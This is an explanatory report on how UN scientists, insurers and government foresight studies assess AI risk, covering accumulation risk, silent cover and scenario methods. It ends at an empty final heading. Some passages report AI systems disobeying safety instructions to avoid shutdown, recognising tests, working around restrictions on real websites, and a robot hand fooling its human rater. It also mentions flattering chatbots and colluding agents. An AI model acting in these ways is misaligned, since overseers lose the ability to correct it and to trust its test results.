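*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General, recommended an international scientific panel to assess AI. It argued that the UN is the foremost forum for dealing with cross-border risks of this scale. The General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. The journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, co-chair the forty-member panel.

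The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Unlike the surveys, the report is based on a review of research and does not rank AI against other dangers. The panel's members speak for themselves rather than for the UN or their governments. They broadly agree on the findings, though not every member endorses every point.

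The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses "systemic risk" loosely. It applies the term to AI agents, systems that act on their own to achieve goals, because several agents could miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude. It also applies the term to chatbots that flatter users and confirm their false or suicidal beliefs. Polycrisis researchers use the term for harm that spreads, but these chatbots can gravely harm many people without the harm spreading from one person to another.

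The Panel's account of the information crisis is closer to that sense. Like the Forum, the Panel fears the effects of fake content, and it adds that AI could create a false impression of public agreement. These effects could weaken trust and democratic debate, which societies need in order to deal with other crises.

Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments. Additional training made language models up to 51% more persuasive, and in one laboratory study a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Researchers found 82 deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. The Panel writes in one passage that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, but it acknowledges in its fuller discussion that experts disagree about the cases. It also says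 that researchers still poorly understand how individual conversations with AI affect society. The experiments show that AI can persuade people but do not establish that it is already breaking down a society's shared sense of reality.

The evidence on cybersecurity is more concrete. Within weeks of testing in 2026, new AI models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use this ability against power grids or hospitals unless defenders use it to repair the software first. The Panel took much of this evidence from Anthropic and Mozilla, although it warns elsewhere that governments depend too heavily on what developers choose to share.

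The Panel also warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". AI could help people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and people could lose control of AI agents. In laboratory tests, AI systems have disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable.

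More recent evidence from outside the laboratory supports the Panel's claim that agents sometimes disobey instructions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. These incidents are far from a catastrophe, and the Panel does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

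Several of the Panel's concerns come from the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Single companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the machines that print them. The Panel worries that this gives a few firms and governments too much economic and political power, including the power to cut other countries off. Homer-Dixon's argument about uniform systems suggests that a fault in a widely used model or chip could also cause failures in many places at once.

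Poorer countries are especially exposed because they depend on foreign systems that they can't inspect or easily adapt. AI models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The UN trade and development body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

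The Panel is much less certain about jobs than the Forum is in its worst case. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but a Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this difference as evidence that the effect depends on a country's institutions. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers. The Panel concludes that research does not yet allow a clear judgement about AI's effect on the labour market.

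AI can also relieve other crises. AI-based monitoring systems track food security in more than 90 countries. In 12 countries, early warnings have led to cash payments or food aid before families ran out of other options, and households ate better and skipped fewer meals. The benefit of the AI is hard to separate from that of the money and food. The Panel stresses that such systems work over the long term only if national institutions adopt them. This fits Mark and colleagues' view that relief from several crises at once requires planning.

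The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. This helps explain why survey respondents doubted institutions' ability to identify AI's dangers. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and models now get nearly perfect scores on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can no longer detect improvement.

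The speed of progress makes this worse. The Panel cited research finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November 2026, the evaluation group METR had put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the Panel plans shorter briefs on urgent topics before then.

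The most serious gap in the Panel's work is the military domain, which the General Assembly excluded from its activities. The Panel therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, military decision systems or the military side of chemical and biological risks. The UN's survey respondents now put war at the centre of global risk, yet the UN's scientific body on AI is not allowed to examine whether military AI makes war more likely. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks in Geneva. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, published by The Science Diplomat, reports that in November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules but left open whether the rules would be binding.

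## Why do insurers and reinsurers worry about AI?

Insurers worry about AI mainly because many of their customers rely on the same few models and cloud providers, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. They also suspect that their existing policies cover AI losses they never charged for. AI has cost them little so far. Business risk managers ranked AI second among their concerns for 2026, but it is not among the twenty largest causes of loss for commercial insurers.

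### What insurers stand to lose

An insurer sets its price before it knows what the cover will cost. It estimates future claims from past ones and loses money if claims exceed the estimate. Liability insurance is especially hard to price because people may sue years after the insurer sold the policy, when courts may have become more generous. A new technology makes pricing harder because it has little claims history.

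Insurers publish reports on emerging risks partly to make up for this. The reinsurer Swiss Re uses its yearly SONAR report to identify risks that are hard to quantify but could have a major impact (Swiss Re, 2025). Reinsurers insure other insurers, so they take on the same risk from many companies.

Insurers could also lose money on their investments, since they invest premiums in shares and bonds until they have to pay claims. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) links the pace and concentration of the AI boom to greater volatility. If AI companies' shares collapsed, insurers' investments could lose value just as shareholders sued the companies' directors, whom insurers cover. The Cascade Institute has also studied AI's risks to financial institutions.

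### AI in the AXA and Allianz surveys

The French insurer AXA and the German insurer Allianz both publish perception surveys, but they ask different questions. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public ranked 20 emerging risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. AXA recruits its experts from its own staff and professional networks. In Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), 3,338 risk managers in 97 countries and territories chose the most important concerns for companies in the coming year.

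| Edition | AI's rank among AXA's experts | AI's rank in the Allianz survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14th | 12th |
| 2023 | 4th | 14th |
| 2024 | 4th | 12th |
| 2025 | 4th | 10th |
| 2026 | 1st | 2nd |

AXA (2023) reported the first big jump in its experts' ranking of AI in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The experts then kept AI in 4th place until 2026, when they ranked it above climate change for the first time. The public took longer to become worried, ranking AI 19th in 2022, 11th in 2023, 7th in 2025 and 2nd in 2026. Climate change is still the public's greatest concern in every generation.

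The risk managers in the Allianz survey showed little concern about AI until the 2026 edition. The surveys ask different questions, which probably explains much of the delay, because someone could expect AI to transform society within a decade without expecting it to hurt their own company next year. Similarly, the World Economic Forum's respondents have consistently ranked AI much higher as a risk over ten years than over two. By 2026 many risk managers seem to have decided that AI already endangered their companies. Allianz Commercial attributes the change to companies' growing use of AI in their core operations.

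Although AI ranked high as a risk, 44% of respondents in the same survey said it brought their industry more benefits than risks, and only 19% said the opposite. The national results are hard to interpret. AI was the top risk in seven countries, including Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, but it was not among the top five anywhere in Latin America in the Forum's survey of business leaders a few months earlier. The two surveys reached different kinds of people, and both may have had few respondents in some countries.

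A third survey suggests that concern about AI varies with seniority and time horizon. Li's *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* reports that 350 risk managers in insurance and finance ranked AI first among 17 emerging risks. But according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Economic and Geopolitical Risks Top C-Suite Concerns in Emerging Risks Survey*, only 8% of the top executives who took part expected AI to have the greatest impact in 2026, while 25% chose financial volatility, their most common answer.

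AXA regards its survey results as confirmation of a polycrisis, because 95% of the experts and 94% of the public it surveyed think crises have recently become more common. The survey shows how widespread this belief is, but not whether it is true. The count of national shocks by Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues stops in 2019, so it cannot show whether crises have become more common since then.

### AI in the Swiss Re and CRO Forum reports

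Insurers were discussing AI well before ChatGPT. The CRO Forum, a group of chief risk officers from large insurance companies, plots emerging risks on a "radar" by their expected impact and timing. Its *Major Trends and Emerging Risk Radar* (2019) already had separate entries for AI and autonomous machines, five years before the World Economic Forum gave AI its own entry. The radar is based on expert judgement rather than insurance claims. For the *Emerging Risk Radar 2022 Update* (2022), a working group rated each risk low, medium or high by how much it thought the risk could matter to insurers over the next five years and beyond.

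Swiss Re's concerns about AI have broadened. In 2023 it focused on hackers who might manipulate or steal AI models, and on fraud and the loss of intellectual property, according to Insurance Business' *Swiss Re unveils report on emerging risks*. Risk & Insurance's *AI, Natural Catastrophes Identified As Most Pressing Emerging Risks* (2024) reported that the following year Swiss Re named AI and natural catastrophes as the two emerging risks that could have the greatest impact within three years. Swiss Re considered liability insurance the most exposed to AI.

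In its 2025 report, Swiss Re discussed AI under digital technology, one of five "structural risks" that already affect insurers, and rated the impact high. It also gave a high rating to deepfakes and disinformation. AI did not have its own heading among the report's eight emerging risks, but this doesn't mean the company had become less worried, because it repeats a risk from earlier years only if there have been significant developments.

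Swiss Re and Allianz cite the growing number of reported AI incidents. Swiss Re found an increase of more than 60% from 2023 to 2024 and attributed a third of the incidents to failures of AI systems. Allianz cites a different count, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, that rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 453 in 2025. The increases may partly reflect greater attention to AI, and the counts don't show how much damage each incident did.

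### Accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Insurance normally works because most misfortunes are unrelated. A fire in one shop does not make a fire in another town more likely, so an insurer that covers thousands of shops can predict its total yearly claims fairly well.

AI makes it harder for insurers to limit losses by spreading risk across different places. In a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz (*Allianz*, 2026), Allianz warns that companies in nearly every industry and country are adopting AI at the same time, often with the same language models, training data, cloud services and data centres. A faulty update to a popular model could therefore make thousands of firms give bad advice or stop work on the same day. An insurer can limit its losses from any one hurricane by covering buildings on several coasts, but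 customers on different continents may use the same model.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries.

A simplified calculation shows how much shared causes matter. Suppose an insurer has n policies and the loss on each has the same standard deviation, s, which measures how far losses typically stray from their average. Suppose also that every pair of losses has the same correlation, r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

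The variance of the total loss (the square of its spread) is the sum of two parts. The individual policies contribute ns², and the links between them contribute n(n − 1)rs². Dividing the total variance by n² and taking the square root gives the spread of the average loss per policy:

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

For 1,000 unrelated policies, this is about 0.03s. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 0.32s, ten times as much, and the 1,000 policies diversify the insurer's risk no better than ten unrelated ones would. Selling 10,000 policies reduces the spread to 0.01s if the losses are unrelated, but leaves it at about 0.32s if the correlation is 0.1, because it can never fall below s√r.

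Suppose each of the 1,000 policies has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year, so the insurer expects ten claims a year on average. If the losses are unrelated, it will almost never have more than twenty. But the average would also be ten if a shared fault caused about 323 claims in one year out of 100 and there were about seven claims in each of the other years. That pattern corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. An insurer that charged enough to cover ten claims a year could make money for decades and then owe about $323 million in a single year.

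The example also shows why a few quiet years are weak evidence of safety. An insurer with this pattern of claims would have about a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster in any ten years, and in the meantime its claims would look better than average.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and some AI losses are probably much less linked. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, argues in Allianz's *AI Risk* that even small deviations can quickly lead to significant losses if companies don't manage them properly. That is a reason to expect more claims, but not necessarily many at once. If the mistakes are unrelated, an insurer can learn how common they are and raise its prices. A shared fault is harder to deal with because the insurer needs enough capital to pay all the claims at once.

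Insurers can cap what each policy pays and pass some of the risk to reinsurers. But reinsurers cover many insurers, so losses from a shared fault could build up at the reinsurers instead. Swiss Re Institute's *Tech-tonic shifts* warned in 2024 that AI risks could accumulate unseen in insurers' portfolios.

Losses can also accumulate at a single physical site. Swiss Re reported in March 2026 that a single AI data centre site could cost up to $20 billion, and listed hail among the dangers. One storm could lead to claims for the building, the equipment and the owner's lost income.

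### "Silent" AI cover

Insurers can accumulate AI risks without noticing because of "silent" AI cover, where existing policies cover AI-related losses that insurers didn't account for when setting prices. For example, if an accountant's AI software misreads a client's finances and the client sues, the accountant's professional indemnity insurance may pay because it covers negligent advice, even if the policy doesn't mention AI.

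Some insurers do not consider this a new problem. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at the Lloyd's of London insurance market and surveyed its members in mid-2025, compares an accountant's reliance on AI to reliance on junior staff, whose mistakes insurers have always covered. The comparison is fair for a single mistake, but copies of one AI model might make the same mistake at different firms on the same day, which junior staff rarely do.

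Insurers also know little about how much silent cover they have sold. The Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI when they sell a policy. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that employees may use AI tools without their company's approval, which makes AI's role harder to trace after a loss. Most insurers are not yet set up to track claims involving AI. They may record the losses under cyber insurance, product liability, or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders against lawsuits.

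Allianz has proposed four categories to make AI losses easier to track:

- **Direct loss:** AI is the main cause, for example when it gives wrong advice.
- **AI-related loss:** AI plays an important part, but the loss arises from a wider problem, such as a company exaggerating what its AI can do.
- **AI-accelerated loss:** Criminals use AI to commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks, or to do so on a larger scale.
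- **AI-dependency loss:** Something else causes the initial failure, but the company relies so heavily on AI that the disruption lasts longer or costs more.

In the last category, AI is an amplifier because it increases the damage from an event it did not cause. "AI-accelerated" is broader than "accelerant" because it covers attacks that AI makes more damaging as well as those it makes more frequent.

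Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but recorded losses would also be low if AI had done little damage so far. Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including shareholder lawsuits and accidents allegedly caused by defective AI safety systems in vehicles. It estimates that these cases could cost the whole industry about $100 million. Swiss Re put the trend for insured losses from natural catastrophes in 2025 at $145 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

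But the number of lawsuits is growing. In the United States, shareholders filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Allianz release on LiveNews.co.nz. Better tracking will probably also raise recorded AI losses, even if real losses stay the same. Insurers will have to separate the effect of better tracking from any real increase before they can tell how large AI losses are.

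### Exclusions, new policies and loss estimates

In mid-2025, Swiss Re wrote that insurers had yet to settle which AI risks to cover, which to exclude and how to word their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The broadest clause excludes such claims for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation.

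An exclusion protects the insurer from accumulation, but the losses then fall on the customer or on the people the customer has harmed. The exclusion may also be difficult to enforce, because the insurer usually has to prove that it applies, and AI's role in a loss is often hard to establish.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover since 2018 for models that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling insurance against AI failures with the backing of Lloyd's underwriters. Such policies state explicitly what is covered and let the insurer examine a system before setting a price. Insurers still face accumulation risk if many of the insured systems depend on the same underlying model.

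The Lloyd's Market Association asked its members how plausible various AI losses were and how large they could be. It multiplied the two scores to get an overall rating out of 25.

| Loss scenario | Plausibility, out of 5 | Size, out of 5 | Overall, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a client wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction shuts down a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
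| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Company recalls a dangerous product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

These ratings suggest only moderate concern, although many boards at Lloyd's had recently ranked AI as their second-biggest risk, after geopolitics. The ratings are also weak evidence, because the association received only 144 responses about 65 scenarios, and no scenario had more than 19. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because they had little data on claims or on customers' use of AI.

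More importantly, respondents to the survey rated each loss separately. Over a third of those who answered about the system shutdown expected it to cost around 15% of the policy's limit, which made it seem minor. But if one fault shut down 1,000 customers with $10 million of cover each, losses of that size would cost insurers $1.5 billion in total. The survey did not ask how likely such a shared failure was. Neither its ratings nor Swiss Re's $20 billion figure for a data centre is an estimate of what a fault in a widely used model would cost.

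### Insurers' interests and the harms they leave out

Insurers gain from public concern about AI because worried customers buy more cover. Swiss Re (2026) says investment in AI is creating new demand for ways to transfer risk. AXA's *In the face of global fragmentation, insurers are pillars of resilience* uses the company's 2025 survey to argue that insurers have a key role in managing connected risks. Allianz, which warns of rising AI losses, also promotes AI as a way to prevent them. It says a ransomware attack can cost 1,000 times more if it leads to data theft and encryption than if the targeted company detects and contains it early. The figure shows the value of early detection, but it does not compare companies that use AI with those that do not.

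Insurers have the opposite interest when paying claims. They benefit from narrow definitions of what a policy covers, and they may emphasise uncertainty about AI to justify exclusions or higher prices. Still, they have a better reason than most survey respondents to judge the danger accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it and competitors can undercut them if they overestimate it. Their prices and exclusions are therefore more informative than their surveys. Allianz's admission that AI causes few confirmed losses is also fairly credible, because it does little to help the company sell cover.

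Even an accurate insurer would measure only part of the harm from AI, because people can suffer badly, for example by losing their jobs, without anyone having an insurance claim. Swiss Re discusses deepfakes mainly as a tool for insurance fraud, whereas the World Economic Forum fears that they could destroy citizens' agreement on basic facts. On work, the Forum worries about mass unemployment, while Swiss Re worries that automation will leave companies without enough skilled people and so lead to costly errors.

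Insured losses also undercount harm to people who cannot afford insurance. Swiss Re acknowledges this problem for extreme heat, which threatens many places where few people have life or health insurance. The same is probably true of AI failures in poor countries. Because insurers commonly exclude war, a conflict that AI helped to start could kill many people but produce relatively few claims.

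## How do governments' long-range studies treat AI?

Most long-range government studies treat AI as something that changes other risks rather than as a catastrophe in its own right. Britain's defence ministry lists growing dependence on AI among 22 trends that will shape the world to 2055, and a Canadian government survey placed runaway AI sixth among 35 possible disruptions. Researchers working under a US law concluded that AI could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely, but found too little evidence to expect it to cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. There is little sign that any of these studies has changed what governments do about AI.

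### How strategic foresight works

Strategic foresight usually begins with horizon scanning, in which analysts look for weak signals, or early signs of a change that may become important. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* describes several sources of these signals, including patents and forecasts pooled from many people.

Analysts then choose the drivers of change, such as ageing populations or a warming climate, and work out how these could affect one another. In one technique, the futures wheel, they write an event in the middle of a page, its direct consequences around it, and the consequences of those further out. In another, cross-impact analysis, they list the drivers as both the rows and the columns of a table and judge how strongly each would affect the others.

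Finally, they build scenarios, often by combining two uncertainties. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), power could stay with states or spread to companies, cities and other groups, and all of these could mainly cooperate or mainly compete. The four resulting scenarios range from one in which strong states work through international institutions to one in which everybody competes and order breaks down.

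Officials can test a policy against each scenario. Suppose a government plans to retrain a million office workers. If AI progress stalls, it may waste the money. If AI takes over most office work, people may retrain for jobs that soon disappear too. A plan that works tolerably well in both cases may be better than one that works perfectly in only one.

A risk ranking can't support this kind of test because it shows how AI compares with other dangers, but not what AI would do or which policies would work. Scenarios address those questions but rarely come with probabilities, so they don't help a minister decide which danger to spend money on first. Many government studies combine the two methods.

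### AI in the British studies

The Ministry of Defence's study looks about 30 years ahead. The study team wrote more than 60 research papers, consulted over 10,000 people and examined nine regions as well as shared spaces such as cyberspace. The study identifies six drivers of change and 22 underlying trends, one of which is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". This trend describes a condition of the future world rather than a danger.

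The UK Ministry of Defence connects technology to several other pressures. It thinks East Asian countries may automate to make up for shrinking workforces, while technological change widens inequality and rivalry over technology strains relations between states. Higher military spending and investment in new technology could also make a miscalculation more likely. The ministry's cross-impact analysis found links between almost all the trends, but this result, like the 705 links in the UN's second survey, reveals little about AI in particular.

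The Ministry also describes five pathways to a future world order without naming AI in its summaries. They present technology mainly as a matter for politics to decide. In the most cooperative pathway, countries agree on how to regulate it. In another, China leads in setting technical standards. Where states grow weak, a network of companies takes charge of regulation.

AI could in turn reshape the world order if a country with much better AI gained enough military or economic power. The Ministry counts technological leadership among the main sources of national power, but none of its pathways or the UN's scenarios begins with a breakthrough or a disaster in AI.

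Another part of the British government, the Government Office for Science, has put AI at the centre of its scenarios. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set from 2023. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five new scenarios range from a slowdown with less disruption than expected to rapid progress that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". They look only about four years ahead, which makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but slower effects on institutions or the balance of power may not appear in that time.

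Britain also keeps two official lists of risks. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, meaning emergencies that could strike suddenly. The UK Government's *Foreword* to the 2023 register describes AI as bringing both opportunities and "a number of risks". The second list, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), came out in July 2025 and covers 26 slower dangers under seven themes, including technology, the environment and the economy. MLex's *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened ‘chronic risks,’ government report says* (2025) reports that these dangers include AI-enabled cybercrime and the concentration of technology.

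AI can fall on both sides of this division. A country might come to depend on one AI supplier over ten years, which is a chronic risk, and then lose the service overnight, which is an acute one. In the Cascade Institute's model, the dependence would be a stress and the outage a trigger, and it would take both to cause the crisis. The Cabinet Office wants officials to use the two lists together, partly to see how today's risks might develop.

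### Canada's "perfect storm"

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, surveyed about 500 officials, foresight experts and other contributors for *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). Respondents rated 35 possible disruptions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and estimated when each could occur. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth on the combined scores.

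Respondents also considered how some of the disruptions were connected. The table shows six that Policy Horizons Canada identified as closely linked.

| Disruption | Combined rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Years away, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true | 1st | 1st | 8th | 3 |
| Emergency response is overwhelmed | 3rd | 7th | 5th | 6 |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4th | 9th | 7th | 4 |
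| Billionaires run the world | 5th | 5th | below 10th | 5 |
| AI runs wild | 6th | 10th | below 10th | 6 |
| Democratic systems break down | 10th | below 10th | 9th | 6 |

AI ranked sixth overall, higher than it ranked for either likelihood or impact alone, because it scored fairly high on both. World war ranked first for impact but missed the top ten for likelihood and for the combined score. Respondents therefore saw runaway AI as quite likely and quite serious, but not as one of the most damaging possible events.

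The wording probably contributed to this. Policy Horizons defined the disruption as a world in which AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society cannot keep up, and people don't widely understand where and how it is used. That is worrying but much milder than a war. Respondents expected it in about 2030, but part of the description already seems to fit. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that the most advanced AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity.

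To study the connections, Policy Horizons asked respondents which two other disruptions each of seven would make more likely. It concluded that the six in the table could reinforce one another in a "perfect storm". In this scenario, AI would flood people with divisive content and exploit weaknesses in power, water and other essential services. Its use of energy and water could also strain supplies and speed up climate change. Competition between companies and between countries would make these problems worse by rewarding those who cut corners on safety.

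Policy Horizons comes closer than the other government studies to describing AI as part of a polycrisis, but its survey cannot support that conclusion. Policy Horizons acknowledges that the links do not imply cause and effect, then argues that they make the six disruptions more likely than their scores suggest. Respondents may already have considered the links in their ratings. Someone who expects AI to fill the internet with convincing fakes would probably have rated both AI and the loss of truth as likely for that reason, so raising the probabilities again would count the same link twice.

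The question also asked only which disruptions would become more likely. Respondents could not record that one might prevent another, for example that AI could help emergency services respond to floods. Any survey of this kind will find disruptions that compound one another rather than the "polysolutions" that critics of the polycrisis idea expect.

The Canadian government has since begun to study AI separately. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025), the first report from a project involving several departments, sets out ten insights about what could shape AI's capabilities and use. It warns that AI may develop too fast for decision-makers to keep up.

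### The European Commission and the OECD

The European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, took a more alarming view of the loss of human power. For its *Risks on the horizon* (2024), researchers scanned for weak signals and imagined several greatly changed future worlds to help identify 40 risks. They then surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

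According to the Joint Research Centre, the experts judged three of the 40 risks to be potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". The last is the closest of the three to the fear of losing control to AI. In the Canadian survey, AI did not rank in the top ten for impact.

The two results may be compatible. Experts would naturally rate "loss of power by humans" as severe because it is a disastrous outcome, while "AI runs wild" describes a situation that might not lead to one. The European experts were also judging the scope and severity of the risks, so their answer doesn't mean they thought humans were likely to lose power.

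Two OECD reports from 2024 differ in what they count as an AI risk. *Mapping emerging critical risks* (Polchar and Santamaria, 2024) mentions the misuse of AI alongside cyberattacks, climate change, resource shortages and geopolitical tensions. Misuse covers criminals who use AI for fraud, but not a hospital's AI system that fails by accident. The other report, which drew on a group of AI experts, names ten priority risks, including accidents in critical systems, the concentration of power, cyberattacks and disinformation.

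The same report lists ten priority benefits of AI, including faster scientific progress and better forecasting. Better forecasts could help governments notice other crises earlier, which could weaken some of the links in a polycrisis. A study that covers only the dangers of AI would miss this effect.

### AI beside five other catastrophes

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the government to assess dangers to human civilisation over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, for help. The centre's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reviewed published research on AI and five other dangers, and compared what harm each could do, how likely it was and how good the evidence was.

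| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions; global effects less certain |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
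| Severe pandemic | Human behaviour makes it more likely; science may make it less severe | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The asteroid and supervolcano rates imply chances over 30 years of about 0.0003% and 0.2%. For AI, Willis and colleagues could cite only surveys. In one, 80 people, including 32 with AI expertise, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. That is 25 times the supervolcano figure, but the comparison means little because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, as there is for eruptions.

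Willis and colleagues therefore gave no probability of their own. They use "deeply uncertain" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. More surveys would not resolve this uncertainty, because the respondents would share it.

Unlike the other five dangers, AI has no physical force of its own. Willis and colleagues compare it to petrol poured on a fire. It could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, or it could fail in ways its users do not notice. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A similar mistake in a power grid or a military system could be much more serious.

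Willis and colleagues come close to the polycrisis view on social and economic disruption. They argue that whether AI turns such disruption into a global catastrophe will depend on how weak and connected the affected systems are, rather than on "revolutionary capabilities". A society with strong institutions and spare capacity might withstand an AI failure that would bring down a fragile one. They also acknowledge that AI could reduce other risks by helping people detect pandemics and asteroids.

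They were much more sceptical that AI could take power from humanity, and found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the risk is deeply uncertain, because a lack of compelling evidence is a poor reason to dismiss a danger that nobody can estimate. They called such ideas thought exercises, but the UN's scientific panel has since reported laboratory tests in which AI systems disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Those tests are far from a takeover, but they provide some of the empirical evidence that was missing in 2024.

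### A false nuclear alarm, step by step

Willis and colleagues think an AI system is unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself. They consider it much more likely that AI would mislead a person who then makes the decision. They sketch a false alarm that leads to retaliation, and their account of common AI failures suggests how the steps in between could work:

1. A military adds AI to the system that tells its leaders whether an attack is under way. Its developers have few real attacks to train it on, so they rely heavily on simulations.
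2. The system receives data unlike anything in its training, or an enemy deliberately feeds it false data. It reports incoming missiles that do not exist.
3. Officers cannot see how it reached this conclusion. They may also trust it too readily.
4. The country's leader believes the warning and orders a nuclear strike in retaliation.
5. The other country is now under real attack and may respond with its own weapons.

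By the fourth step AI has no further role, and the rest of the scenario depends on existing weapons and human decisions. AI has made the war more likely but not more destructive, so it is an accelerant in this scenario. Willis and colleagues use "amplify" both for this effect and for making a disaster worse, which can obscure the difference.

The scenario, like the Forum's example of a misread missile test, shows the limits of human oversight, one of the main remedies Willis and colleagues discuss. Oversight would help only if officers had other sources of information and enough time to consult them.

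AI could also lead to war when it works as intended. A government might believe that AI and better sensors could find all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and strike first in the hope of destroying them. Willis and colleagues do not estimate the probability of either path, so their scenarios do not show how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war.

### The end of America's *Global Trends*

*Global Trends*, the best-known American foresight study, has ended. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, US intelligence officials began the series in 1997 and published a new edition every four or five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. The last edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It treated technology, including AI, as one of four structural forces, along with demographics, the environment and economics.

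Officials had drafted the next Global Trends report by 2025, but Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, rejected it and abolished the team that wrote it. Her office, the ODNI, claims in its *Fact Sheet* that the draft broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials instead attributed the decision to the draft's warnings about climate change.

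The closure was also part of a wider staff cut. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the office would shrink from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,300. The government withheld the draft, so outsiders could not judge whether the criticism was fair or learn the draft's conclusions about AI.

### Have the studies changed policy?

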